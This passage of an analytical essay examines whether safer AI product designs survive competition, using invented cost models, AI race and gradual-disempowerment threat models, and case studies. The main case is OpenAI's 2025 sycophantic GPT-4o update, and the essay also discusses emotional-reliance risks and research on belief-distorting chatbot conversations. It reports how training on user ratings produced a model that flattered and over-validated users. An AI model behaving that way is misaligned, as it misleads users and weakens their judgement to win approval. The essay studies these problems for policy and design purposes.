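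| Harms add up | 60% of them switch to unchanged rivals | 10% |
| The least careful company sets the risk | Rivals change nothing | None until every company adopts it |

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption does not hold for much of the harm from overreliance, because that harm is the sum of separate harms to individual users. A student who learns less because a chatbot gives away the answers is worse off whatever chatbot other students use. Redesigning the chatbots used by a quarter of the market would therefore prevent about a quarter of this harm.

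When users switch to rival products, a redesign does less good and can increase total harm. For example, if a company has 25 of a market's 100 users, and its product causes one unit of harm per user while its rivals' products cause two, total harm is 25 plus 150, or 175 units. If a redesign makes the company's product harmless but 15 of its users switch, the rivals' products will have 90 users and total harm will rise to 180 units.

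When the least careful company sets the risk, one company's redesign achieves nothing by itself. If four firms hold copies of the same medical records and a thief always attacks the worst-protected copy, better protection at the other three is useless. But few risks depend entirely on the least careful company. If each firm instead has an independent 10% chance of leaking the records in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 34%. One firm that eliminates its own risk lowers this to 27%.

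The assumption is also about one agent, and a redesign can change the behaviour of many at once. A new approve button on the platform where rival firms store their code would affect thousands of engineers, not just one who decides to read more carefully. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's recommendation to shift people's behaviour "in a coordinated way". The argument from reach is therefore strong against a redesign that one competitor adopts alone, but much weaker against a change to something that competitors share.

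### The argument from market selection

A redesign with wide reach is no use if companies soon remove it. The argument that they will runs as follows:

1. Markets select designs for use, cost and speed.
2. Safer designs give up some use, cost or speed.
3. Designs that give these up lose out to designs that do not.
4. So safer designs vanish unless the selection changes.

The conclusion follows if the three premises always hold. None of them does, but the exceptions are narrower than defenders of redesign might hope.

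### Whether buyers reward safety

Premise 1 leaves out buyers who will pay for reliability. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the standard economic account of product safety. If buyers know how safe each product is and prefer safer ones, they will refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it, and its maker's reputation will suffer. A bank might pay Firm A extra for code that somebody has read, in which case the market would favor the locked approve button.

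This works only if the bank can tell whether anyone read the code. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that buyers of AI will usually lack such information, much as they cannot judge the safety of aviation software. Buyers could wait and see which products fail, but people would get hurt in the meantime. Buyers also have little reason to pay for other people's safety. Their example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners.

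Heavy use does not prove that users are glad a product exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Some of the choices could have real consequences, so students had a reason to answer honestly. Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while everyone else stayed. But TikTok users would have paid an average of $24, and Instagram users $6, to have every participant at their university leave together, themselves included. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something.

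The paper explains this with a function u(x, X) for a person's well-being, where x is 1 if the person uses the product and 0 if not, and X is the share of other people who use it. Economists normally value a product by comparing u(1, X) with u(0, X), which is life without the product while others keep it. Bursztyn and colleagues compare u(1, X) with u(0, 0), which is life where nobody has it. For the average TikTok user, the first comparison gives a gain of $55 and the second a loss of $24. The difference implies that being left out costs about $79 over four weeks, and people use TikTok partly to avoid that cost.

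The students were volunteers, and only about half of those who began the surveys chose to take part. The joint shutdown would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey estimated the chance of that at about 45%. Still, participants who thought the shutdown was more likely favored it more. The researchers also found no similar trap for map apps, so a general dislike of technology does not explain the result.

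Here the market's selection is worse than premise 1 suggests, because a company can win users by making life harder for people who stay away. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, points out that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without accounts. The experiment also has some good news for redesign, because people who would not give up a feature alone may welcome a limit that applies to everyone.

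### Safer designs that cost nothing

Premise 2 is false for some designs. A review screen that opens on untested code doesn't have to take longer to read than one that opens on a summary. In the experiment with manipulative chatbots, a plain warning protected people better than a warning that made them write a reply. When a change makes a product both better and more engaging, competition helps spread it.

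The usual reply is partly right that firms will adopt improvements that take no extra time or money without being persuaded, and that the hard cases are designs that slow people down. However, firms don't find all of these improvements by themselves. And a designer who can't eliminate the extra time and money that careful review takes may still reduce them enough that a firm has little reason to drop it.

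Whether a redesign is "free" also depends on whose interests one counts. Recording "read" and "approved" changes separately takes no extra time, but the managers whom the records would embarrass may be the ones who choose the software.

### Market power and slack

A slower design loses out only if its owner cannot withstand being slower. A firm with loyal customers, few rivals or large profits has some slack, which it could use for careful review. Premise 3 is therefore weakest where competition is weakest. But slack doesn't give the firm a motive to keep a safer design, and the firm could just as well use its market power to sustain a worse one.

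Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, show both possibilities in one model. Each platform earns money from the time a user spends on it, and chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is less worthwhile to join, but once the user has joined, each further minute on it is more tempting. The user sees how addictive the services are, decides which to join, and then divides limited time among them. A platform therefore has a reason to be less addictive, to get the user to join, and a reason to be more addictive, to take the user's time from its rivals.

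In the version behind the paper's graphs, spending time *a* on a service with addictiveness *d* gives the user 1 − e^−(a−d), and each unit of time costs the user 0.5. Solving this for two limits on the user's total time gives:

| Time available | One platform | Two platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Addictiveness 0, user gains 0.14 | Addictiveness 0.05, user gains 0.11 |
| 1.0 | Addictiveness 0.31, user gains 0 | Addictiveness 0.16, user gains 0.07 |

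When the user has little time, a monopolist already gets all of it and has no reason to add addictive features, but two rivals add them to take time from each other. The user is then worse off than with a monopolist, even with a second service to enjoy. When the user has plenty of time, a monopolist makes its service as addictive as it can without driving the user away. Adding a rival then makes the user better off, because the user has somewhere else to go.

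According to other results in the paper, competition would push addictiveness to zero if each user could join only one platform. Addictiveness would also be zero if platforms charged a fixed price instead of selling attention, though users might still be worse off after paying. A limit on usage can help, but no user has a reason to adopt one voluntarily, since one person's habits do not change what platforms build. When addictive features are expensive enough to develop, all the platforms would earn more under a shared cap on addictiveness, but each would want to exceed the cap if the others kept to it.

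The model has a single far-sighted user and leaves out the pull of friends already on a platform. It shows that more competition can make designs worse or better, but not which is more common. Rivals also do not always copy a harmful design. In another model, from *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), a platform may respond to its rival becoming more addictive by showing fewer advertisements, and may even end up with more use than before.

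### What Firm A gains from reading its code

Adding prices to the code-review example shows where these pressures come from. All the figures are invented. Firm A pays its engineers €60 an hour, so reading 100 changes a week for 30 minutes each costs €3,000 a week. The reading catches two faults a week that would otherwise reach the public. Each would cost Firm A €500 in repairs and refunds, and outsiders €5,000.

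| Weekly effect of full review | Firm A | Firm A and outsiders together |
|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided | €1,000 | €11,000 |
| Cost of review | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Net result | €2,000 loss | €8,000 gain |

Firm A skips the review, but competition is only part of the problem. Even without Firm B, a firm that cared only about profit would skip the review, because ten-elevenths of the benefit goes to people who pay the firm nothing for it.

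Making review faster can change the result. Each minute of review per change costs €100 a week, so review pays for itself if it takes less than 10 minutes and engineers still catch both faults. If hurried engineers caught only 1.5 faults a week on average, they would have to finish in under 7.5 minutes.

Another way is to make Firm A bear more of the damage. To justify spending €3,000 on review, each of the two faults must cost the firm more than €1,500. The firm must therefore bear over €1,000 of the outsiders' loss per fault, which is only a fifth of the harm. Insurance, contracts or liability law could each achieve this.

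A designer can also limit the review to the changes most likely to contain faults. Reading only the 20 changes a week that touch personal data costs €600. If both faults are among those 20, Firm A gains a net €400 a week with no change in the law. If only one is, the firm loses €100 a week and will probably drop the plan. Whether the locked button survives could therefore depend on how well the software predicts which changes contain faults.

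### When rivals can agree

Competition makes the problem harder. Suppose that Firm A and Firm B now each bear €1,500 of the outsiders' loss per fault. Catching two faults a week then saves a firm €4,000, so review leaves it €1,000 better off. But suppose also that a firm ships later if it reviews and its rival does not, and so loses €1,500 of business a week to the rival.

| Weekly gain or loss | B reviews | B skips |
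|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | A gains €1,000, B gains €1,000 | A loses €500, B gains €1,500 |
| **A skips** | A gains €1,500, B loses €500 | Neither gains |

A is €500 better off skipping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip, and each gives up the €1,000 a week it would have had if both had reviewed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm would review regardless of what its rival does only if it had to bear more than €1,750 of the outsiders' loss per fault, instead of the €1,000 that was enough without competition.

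In this version both firms would welcome a lock that neither could remove, and a vendor that sells to both might be able to provide one. With the original prices neither firm would want the lock, because each would lose €2,000 a week if both reviewed, and only outsiders would suffer if both skipped review. Voluntary agreements can therefore stop firms from doing things they themselves regret, but they cannot make firms pay to prevent harm that falls entirely on others.

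Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, gain a lot if all of them cooperate, lose little if others fail to reciprocate, gain little from cheating, and lose a lot if everyone cheats. This cooperation covers only the level of safety, so the companies can still compete over everything else.

A and B have a fair chance by these standards if they meet every week. If they agree to review and A then cheats, A gains an extra €500 a week until B notices and stops reviewing too. After that, A gives up €1,000 every week. Cheating leaves A worse off if B notices soon. But if B takes 12 weeks to notice, A gains €6,000 first, which may appeal to a manager who expects to change jobs before the losses begin. The vendor could shorten the delay by showing each firm, or an auditor both trust, how many changes the other firm's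 engineers actually read.

Competitive pressure also depends on how much a firm loses by shipping later. If the delay cost a firm only €900 of business a week instead of €1,500, each firm would review whatever the other did. Askell and colleagues accept that being first may bring little advantage in AI, because later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They describe their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. They also warn that if AI progresses very rapidly, companies may face something closer to a single decisive contest than a long series, and so have less reason to keep an agreement.

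Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, given that they too gain from reaching the market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces together make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Companies also consist of people, many of whom care about what their products do. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies are motivated only by profit, to examine the worst case, but they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

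### A race with one winner

Firms A and B compete for customers every week, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher contest, in which several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

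A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the first team scores 1 − e, where e is "enmity". Teams with an enmity of 0 don't mind who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n equally careful teams are competing, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes disaster more likely by ε if it does, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If this value is above 1, they choose complete safety.

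If μ is 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, everyone's capabilities public | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, everyone's capabilities public | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk, though extra teams can sometimes lower it if each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, more information also raises the risk. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay in front, whereas a team that knows nothing about capabilities has less to react to. This result is consistent with the advice to let Firms A and B see each other's review records, because the model concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, while A and B need to know how careful their rivals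 are.

The important quantity for redesign is μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, raising μ from 1 to 2 reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. Armstrong and colleagues think that the technology largely determines μ, though they suggest favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Redesign can also reduce that advantage. A tool that cuts proper review from 30 minutes to nine also cuts the head start that a rival gets from skipping it.

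The percentages depend on values that nobody has measured, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes that there is a single race with a definite finish and that teams respond perfectly to each other. Askell and colleagues consider such a finish speculative and point out that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. In such a race, a company with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

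### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of the selection argument, extending it from products to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute in each role, that dependence weakens, and people could permanently lose their influence even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

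Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall well behind companies that hand decisions to AI, perhaps so far that they can no longer compete. They argue that this competitive pressure would grow, because a firm that expects AI to take over a task has less reason to train people to do it. If Firm A stops teaching engineers to read code, a proper review that takes 30 minutes today might take an hour in a few years, which would double the weekly cost of reviews to €6,000.

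Kulveit and colleagues also doubt the exception in the selection argument, that safer designs can last if the selection changes. Governments and public opinion would have to change it, but companies that profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence both. A country that held back for the sake of its citizens might also fall behind countries that did not. Kulveit and colleagues recommend limits on AI's influence, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get round a limit grows with the value it sacrifices.

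The paper argues from incentives but doesn't measure how strong they are. A reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, criticises this omission. If AI systems are trustworthy, the few dozen people in charge of the most powerful organisations could have honest advisers far cleverer than themselves warning them of catastrophe. The reply questions why these people would go on competing until they lost control, and calls for a concrete comparison between the pressure to compete and their interest in staying in charge. It accepts that they could lose control this way if the AI systems are not trustworthy.

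Good advice would not be enough by itself, because firms A and B can both read the table of their gains and losses and still skip the review. But a few dozen decision-makers can watch each other and make deals much more easily than thousands of companies can, so the objection is strong only where power is concentrated. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. If the disruption damaged the businesses and institutions that pay for AI, progress could slow and the pressure could ease.

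Kulveit and colleagues' point about incentives to get round a limit also applies to small redesigns, where it is partly encouraging. At the original prices, a lock on all 100 changes costs Firm A €2,000 a week more than it saves, and the firm can recover that sum by getting round the lock. A lock on the 20 riskiest changes saves the firm €400 a week if both faults are among them, so it then has no financial reason to remove the lock.

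## What happened to redesigns in AI products

We can easily work out whether Firm A should keep the lock because the example includes the costs and savings. Real companies have less information, and they can best measure whether users like a product and come back to it. Their record with safer designs is mixed. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT within days, but its chief executive considered the replacement too flattering as well.

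### Responsible AI work inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in companies who work on "responsible AI", a broad label for efforts to make AI fair, safe, private and understandable. More than 120 of the studies report that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff describe small teams, deadlines set to suit the product launch, and resistance from leaders when their work would cost money or cause a delay. Start-ups seem to have the most trouble finding time for it, because they are struggling to survive.

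Over the same period, companies adopted more tools and policies for responsible AI. Before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of the free software for testing whether a model treats groups of people fairly. Since 2023, many have reported using it at work. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

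These two findings are compatible, because a company can adopt a checklist without letting it delay anything. Practitioners worry that the work is becoming box-ticking. The spread of tools is therefore weak evidence that companies will keep a redesign that loses them users or slows them down.

The figure of 120 also needs some care because it is a count of papers rather than companies. Most of the studies rely on interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who work on responsible AI may also be inclined to think it deserves more money. The low priority described in the review is good reason to think that many safer designs never get built, but the review does not count how many companies built one and later removed it.

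Deng and colleagues also report what has persuaded leaders to pay for this work. In two of the studies, efforts to make AI systems explain their output gained support once customers were visibly asking for them. Leaders are also more willing to support work that takes less effort, or when they expect regulation or worry about the company's reputation. Some practitioners warn that appealing to profit tends to produce superficial changes, because the company stops once further changes would bring no more good publicity.

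Training individual employees to notice problems may achieve little without such support. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. She and a colleague learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families and wanted help with its installation of the company's software. They drafted a letter of objection. Their immediate manager seemed supportive, but a senior executive basically answered "do your job", and the company hired an outside contractor to help the client.

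Francine had noticed an ethical problem and spoken up, which is what most ethics tools for designers prepare people to do. Wong concludes that researchers should also try to redesign the processes by which companies make decisions, such as product reviews. One story from 2018 cannot show how often this happens, and it concerns a client rather than a feature. But it suggests checking, when a company releases a risky design, whether the people who saw the problem had the authority to stop it.

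### The flattering update of April 2025

In early 2025 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months with further training. In one stage, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

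An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. An honest answer gets 8 out of 10 from the main signal and 4 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If the main signal counts for only 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6, so training can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody at the company wants one.

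Before releasing an update, OpenAI A/B tests it by giving it to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Experienced staff also talk to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". The April update did well with users, but some of the staff had doubts. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April.

Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

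### Two accounts of the decision

OpenAI published its explanation a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. The two accounts agree on the outline but differ on some details.

| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
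|---|---|---|
| User tests | Users who tried the update seemed to like it | They were also more likely to come back daily, according to four employees |
| Staff doubts | Some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, according to three employees |
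| Version restored | More balanced | Also too flattering |

The best-established fact is that OpenAI gave more weight to the user tests than to the testers' doubts. The company admits this, calls it "the wrong call", and had little reason to invent it. It is less certain that return visits influenced the choice, but OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the *Times* on the record that the company had been tracking how often people used the product since early 2023.

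The remedy depends on which account of staff doubts is right. If nobody had identified sycophancy as the problem, a better test would probably have caught it, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. If a whole team had identified it, the company also needed to give that team more say. Neither account shows that fear of a particular competitor led to the release. Managers may have believed that an update users liked was a better update.

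Hill and Valentino-DeVries make the stronger case about the restored version. OpenAI went back to its late-March update. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. That update had also improved the model's mathematics, science and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further.

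Language models are harder to redesign in practice because their behaviors can be trained in together. The vendor of the review software can remove the lock from its approve button without changing anything else. OpenAI had trained flattery and better coding into the same model, so the quickest way to remove the flattery would also have removed the coding improvements.

### Break reminders and a less agreeable model

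After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. On 4 August 2025 it added reminders during long sessions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows one of these reminders, a box that asks whether this is a good time for a break and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". One click dismisses the box, so it adds very little friction, and the announcement offered no evidence that the reminders led people to stop.

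In the same post, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people had done what they came to do, but that it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. A break reminder does little harm by that measure, because someone who stops tonight can still come back tomorrow, so it is a smaller commercial risk than making the chatbot less pleasant.

OpenAI took that risk a few days later, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. The new model validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it could still miss a harmful pattern that developed over a long conversation.

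Some users said they had lost a friend. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from this period and found that more than a third of the users treated GPT-4o as more than a tool and over a fifth called it a companion, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. OpenAI soon brought the model back for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports.

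The clearest sign of competitive pressure came in October 2025. Four employees told the *Times* that Turley had declared a "Code Orange", writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The safer design was already in the product when Turley wrote this, so it is direct evidence about whether such a redesign survives competitive pressure.

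OpenAI responded by letting users choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "quirky", and later adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. The company did not make GPT-4o the default again, and it had already released an update on 3 October meant to handle distressed users better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* describes a new test for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence. A warm chatbot can still disagree with people, so more warmth need not mean more flattery. There is little sign that the pressure undid the company's work on mental health.

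### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that newer models now had the warmth people had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

Although the group protesting was small, a petition to keep the model reportedly attracted more than 20,000 signatures. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Some users tried to build their own versions of the model, as *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes. OpenAI went ahead with the decision on 13 February. Four days later, it was due to shut off the version of GPT-4o that outside developers knew as "chatgpt-4o-latest", according to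 OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how much people wanted the model, because only paying subscribers had regained access to it in August. If OpenAI was counting from the 800 million weekly users it had in late 2025, 0.1% would be 800,000 people. Still, the group was small enough for the company to disappoint, and by then it had given most other users something they liked.

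VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reports a view that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because the model was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. Mediation-aware design would predict this. A product that changes what its users want also changes how hard it will be to redesign later, so there is reason to act before people become attached. But people also campaign to save radio programmes and chocolate bars, and some subscribers said they just needed more time to move their creative work to another model.

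### ChatGPT by late 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI still encouraged teenagers to take breaks from ChatGPT, a year after it introduced break reminders. The evidence on the chatbot's behaviour is less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on that month's new models, describes tests in which simulated users try to draw the model into harmful replies over a long conversation. The table converts some of the scores into the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules.

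| Replies that broke the rules | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 18.4% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 1.3% | 1.1% | 3.9% |

These conversations are deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use should be far lower. The August model did better on self-harm than GPT-5.3 but worse than the model it replaced. OpenAI calls that decline statistically significant, but doesn't say the same about the change in emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because a trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies.

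This resembles April 2025, when good results from users also outweighed a warning. But the process had improved by 2026. The live test in 2025 measured whether people liked the model, whereas in 2026 the company looked for the harmful replies themselves. The report does not give the size of the live trial, so it is unclear whether it was large enough to detect a rare harm.

Users disagree about whether ChatGPT's flattery has lessened. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* quotes some who think it is as bad as ever, although five tests by the site's reporter suggested otherwise. Several US states have taken OpenAI to court. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, summarise complaints that eight states filed on 14 October. The complaints cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase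 engagement and build dependency. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit that calls the chatbot addictive to children. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). These are all allegations, but if courts accept them, keeping a design that attracts users could become expensive.

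### Whether users prefer the riskier behaviour

OpenAI's A/B test suggests that people like flattery, but the two versions it compared differed in many ways. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) better isolated the effect of flattery. The study first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

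They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a sycophantic AI and others got one that was less ready to take their side. Those with the sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

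That is a problem for a company that wants to reduce flattery, because the harmful version would get higher ratings. But the experiments recorded what people said they would do after a brief exchange, which is a poor guide to whether they would still like the product after a month.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to actions they would not otherwise choose. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.

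In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got more thumbs-up than average. But ratings were below average when users seemed to have actually acted against their own values on Claude's advice, or to have adopted its judgements in place of their own. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

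The result is less certain because several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, few users rate their conversations, and an automated analysis can misread a conversation. But it fits the GPT-4o episode, where flattery did well in a short test and then annoyed many people within two days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. So a company that waited longer before asking users for their opinion would correct some of the bias towards riskier designs, but not all of it, because some people never find out that the AI misled them.

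Small tests also miss rare harms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to noticeably change the average result. The vendor of the review software has the same problem. It could find out within a week how engineers liked the locked button, but without the lock, a leak might happen only once in several years.

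A company can avoid the conflict with users' preferences by making the safer design optional. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students with questions and hints, much like the tutor in Bastani and colleagues' experiment in Turkey. Students using study mode can switch back to ordinary ChatGPT at any time, an option the students given the tutor in the experiment did not have.

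There is little good public evidence on how many students choose such modes, or for which tasks. The most useful figure would be the share of homework questions that students ask in study mode, rather than the number of students who have ever tried it, since some may have used it only once. If that share were only 5%, even a perfect tutor would not affect the other 95%. GPT-4o's last months suggest that few people keep using a non-default option, even one that some users love. If so, a safer design will get more use as the default than as an option.

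### A safer model that gave up some ability

The Chinese company Moonshot made a model worse at hacking for the sake of safety and kept its place in the market, at least for a while. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, still ranked it first on an index of general ability among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

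The purpose was to prevent misuse, so the case is not about structural risk. It is still relevant because the company gave something up and did not fall behind. One reason may be that most customers do not buy a general model to attack computer networks, so they hardly noticed the loss. ChatGPT's warmth was different because some customers were paying for it.

The case also shows that a redesign can survive without having much effect. The previous Kimi model scored 33% on the same test. The new one would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Since the weights are public, someone else could also train the missing material back in, and Moonshot couldn't stop them. The redesign has also lasted only two months so far, and if a rival released an equally good model with full hacking ability, companies that test their own security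 might prefer it.

### How the survival argument fares

The argument's first premise, that markets select designs for use, cost and speed, fits much of what happened at OpenAI. The company chose an update because users liked it, and later worried that a safer model was not attracting enough users. But users can also favour safety when they can see the problem. Public complaints led OpenAI to remove the update faster than any rival could have forced it to, and Deng and colleagues found cases in which customers asked for safer work.

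GPT-5 lost some of its appeal and Kimi K3.1 Pro lost some of its ability, which supports the second premise, that safer designs give something up. The break reminders are a partial exception, but they may give up little only because they have little effect, since users can dismiss them with one click.

The third premise, that designs which give something up lose out, has the least support. OpenAI kept its less agreeable default under heavy pressure and withdrew the model that its most devoted users wanted, and Moonshot's model stayed ahead of its open-weight rivals. Neither company abandoned its safer design. These cases better support the prediction that companies will soften a redesign that gives something up, or move part of it into the settings, before they abandon it. Anthropic took a different course with its permission prompts, replacing them with an automated check.

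However, cases that reach the news are a poor sample. The April update became famous because its flattery was ridiculous. The March version was milder, and OpenAI could restore it for hundreds of millions of people with far less protest. If subtle problems draw less attention, the public record will underrepresent designs that slowly did harm, compared with those bad enough for users to mock.

Publicity also changes what a company does next. OpenAI made its later decisions while journalists, regulators and grieving families were watching. A vendor of review software that drops its lock after a disappointing A/B test will face no such scrutiny, and probably nobody outside the company will hear about it. Reporters also don't write about a safeguard that a company quietly keeps for five years. To estimate how often redesigns survive, someone would have to list the safeguards in, say, 50 ordinary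 AI products at launch and check a year later which are still there and on by default.

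## Laws, liability and gatekeepers that keep a redesign in place

Firm A can remove the lock on its approve button without anyone outside noticing, and at the original prices this saves it €2,000 a week. According to the argument that markets weed out safer designs, such designs survive only if somebody changes what the market rewards. A government can require every firm to use the design, a court can make a firm pay for the harm it causes, or a platform owner can impose the design on everyone who depends on the platform.

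| | Who bears the cost | How firms can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires the design | Every firm the law covers, and users who lose time | Build a useless version that fits the wording, stay outside the definitions, or move abroad |
| The maker pays for harm | The maker and its insurer, then customers through higher prices | Disclaim responsibility in the contract, or count on victims being unable to prove the cause |
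| A platform owner imposes the design | Companies that depend on the platform | Use a method the owner cannot detect, or switch platforms |

None of these makes careful review cheaper, so a law requiring both firms to read every change would still cost each of them money. But neither would lose business to the other by obeying, and outsiders would avoid €10,000 a week in losses from each firm.

### Cars that would not start

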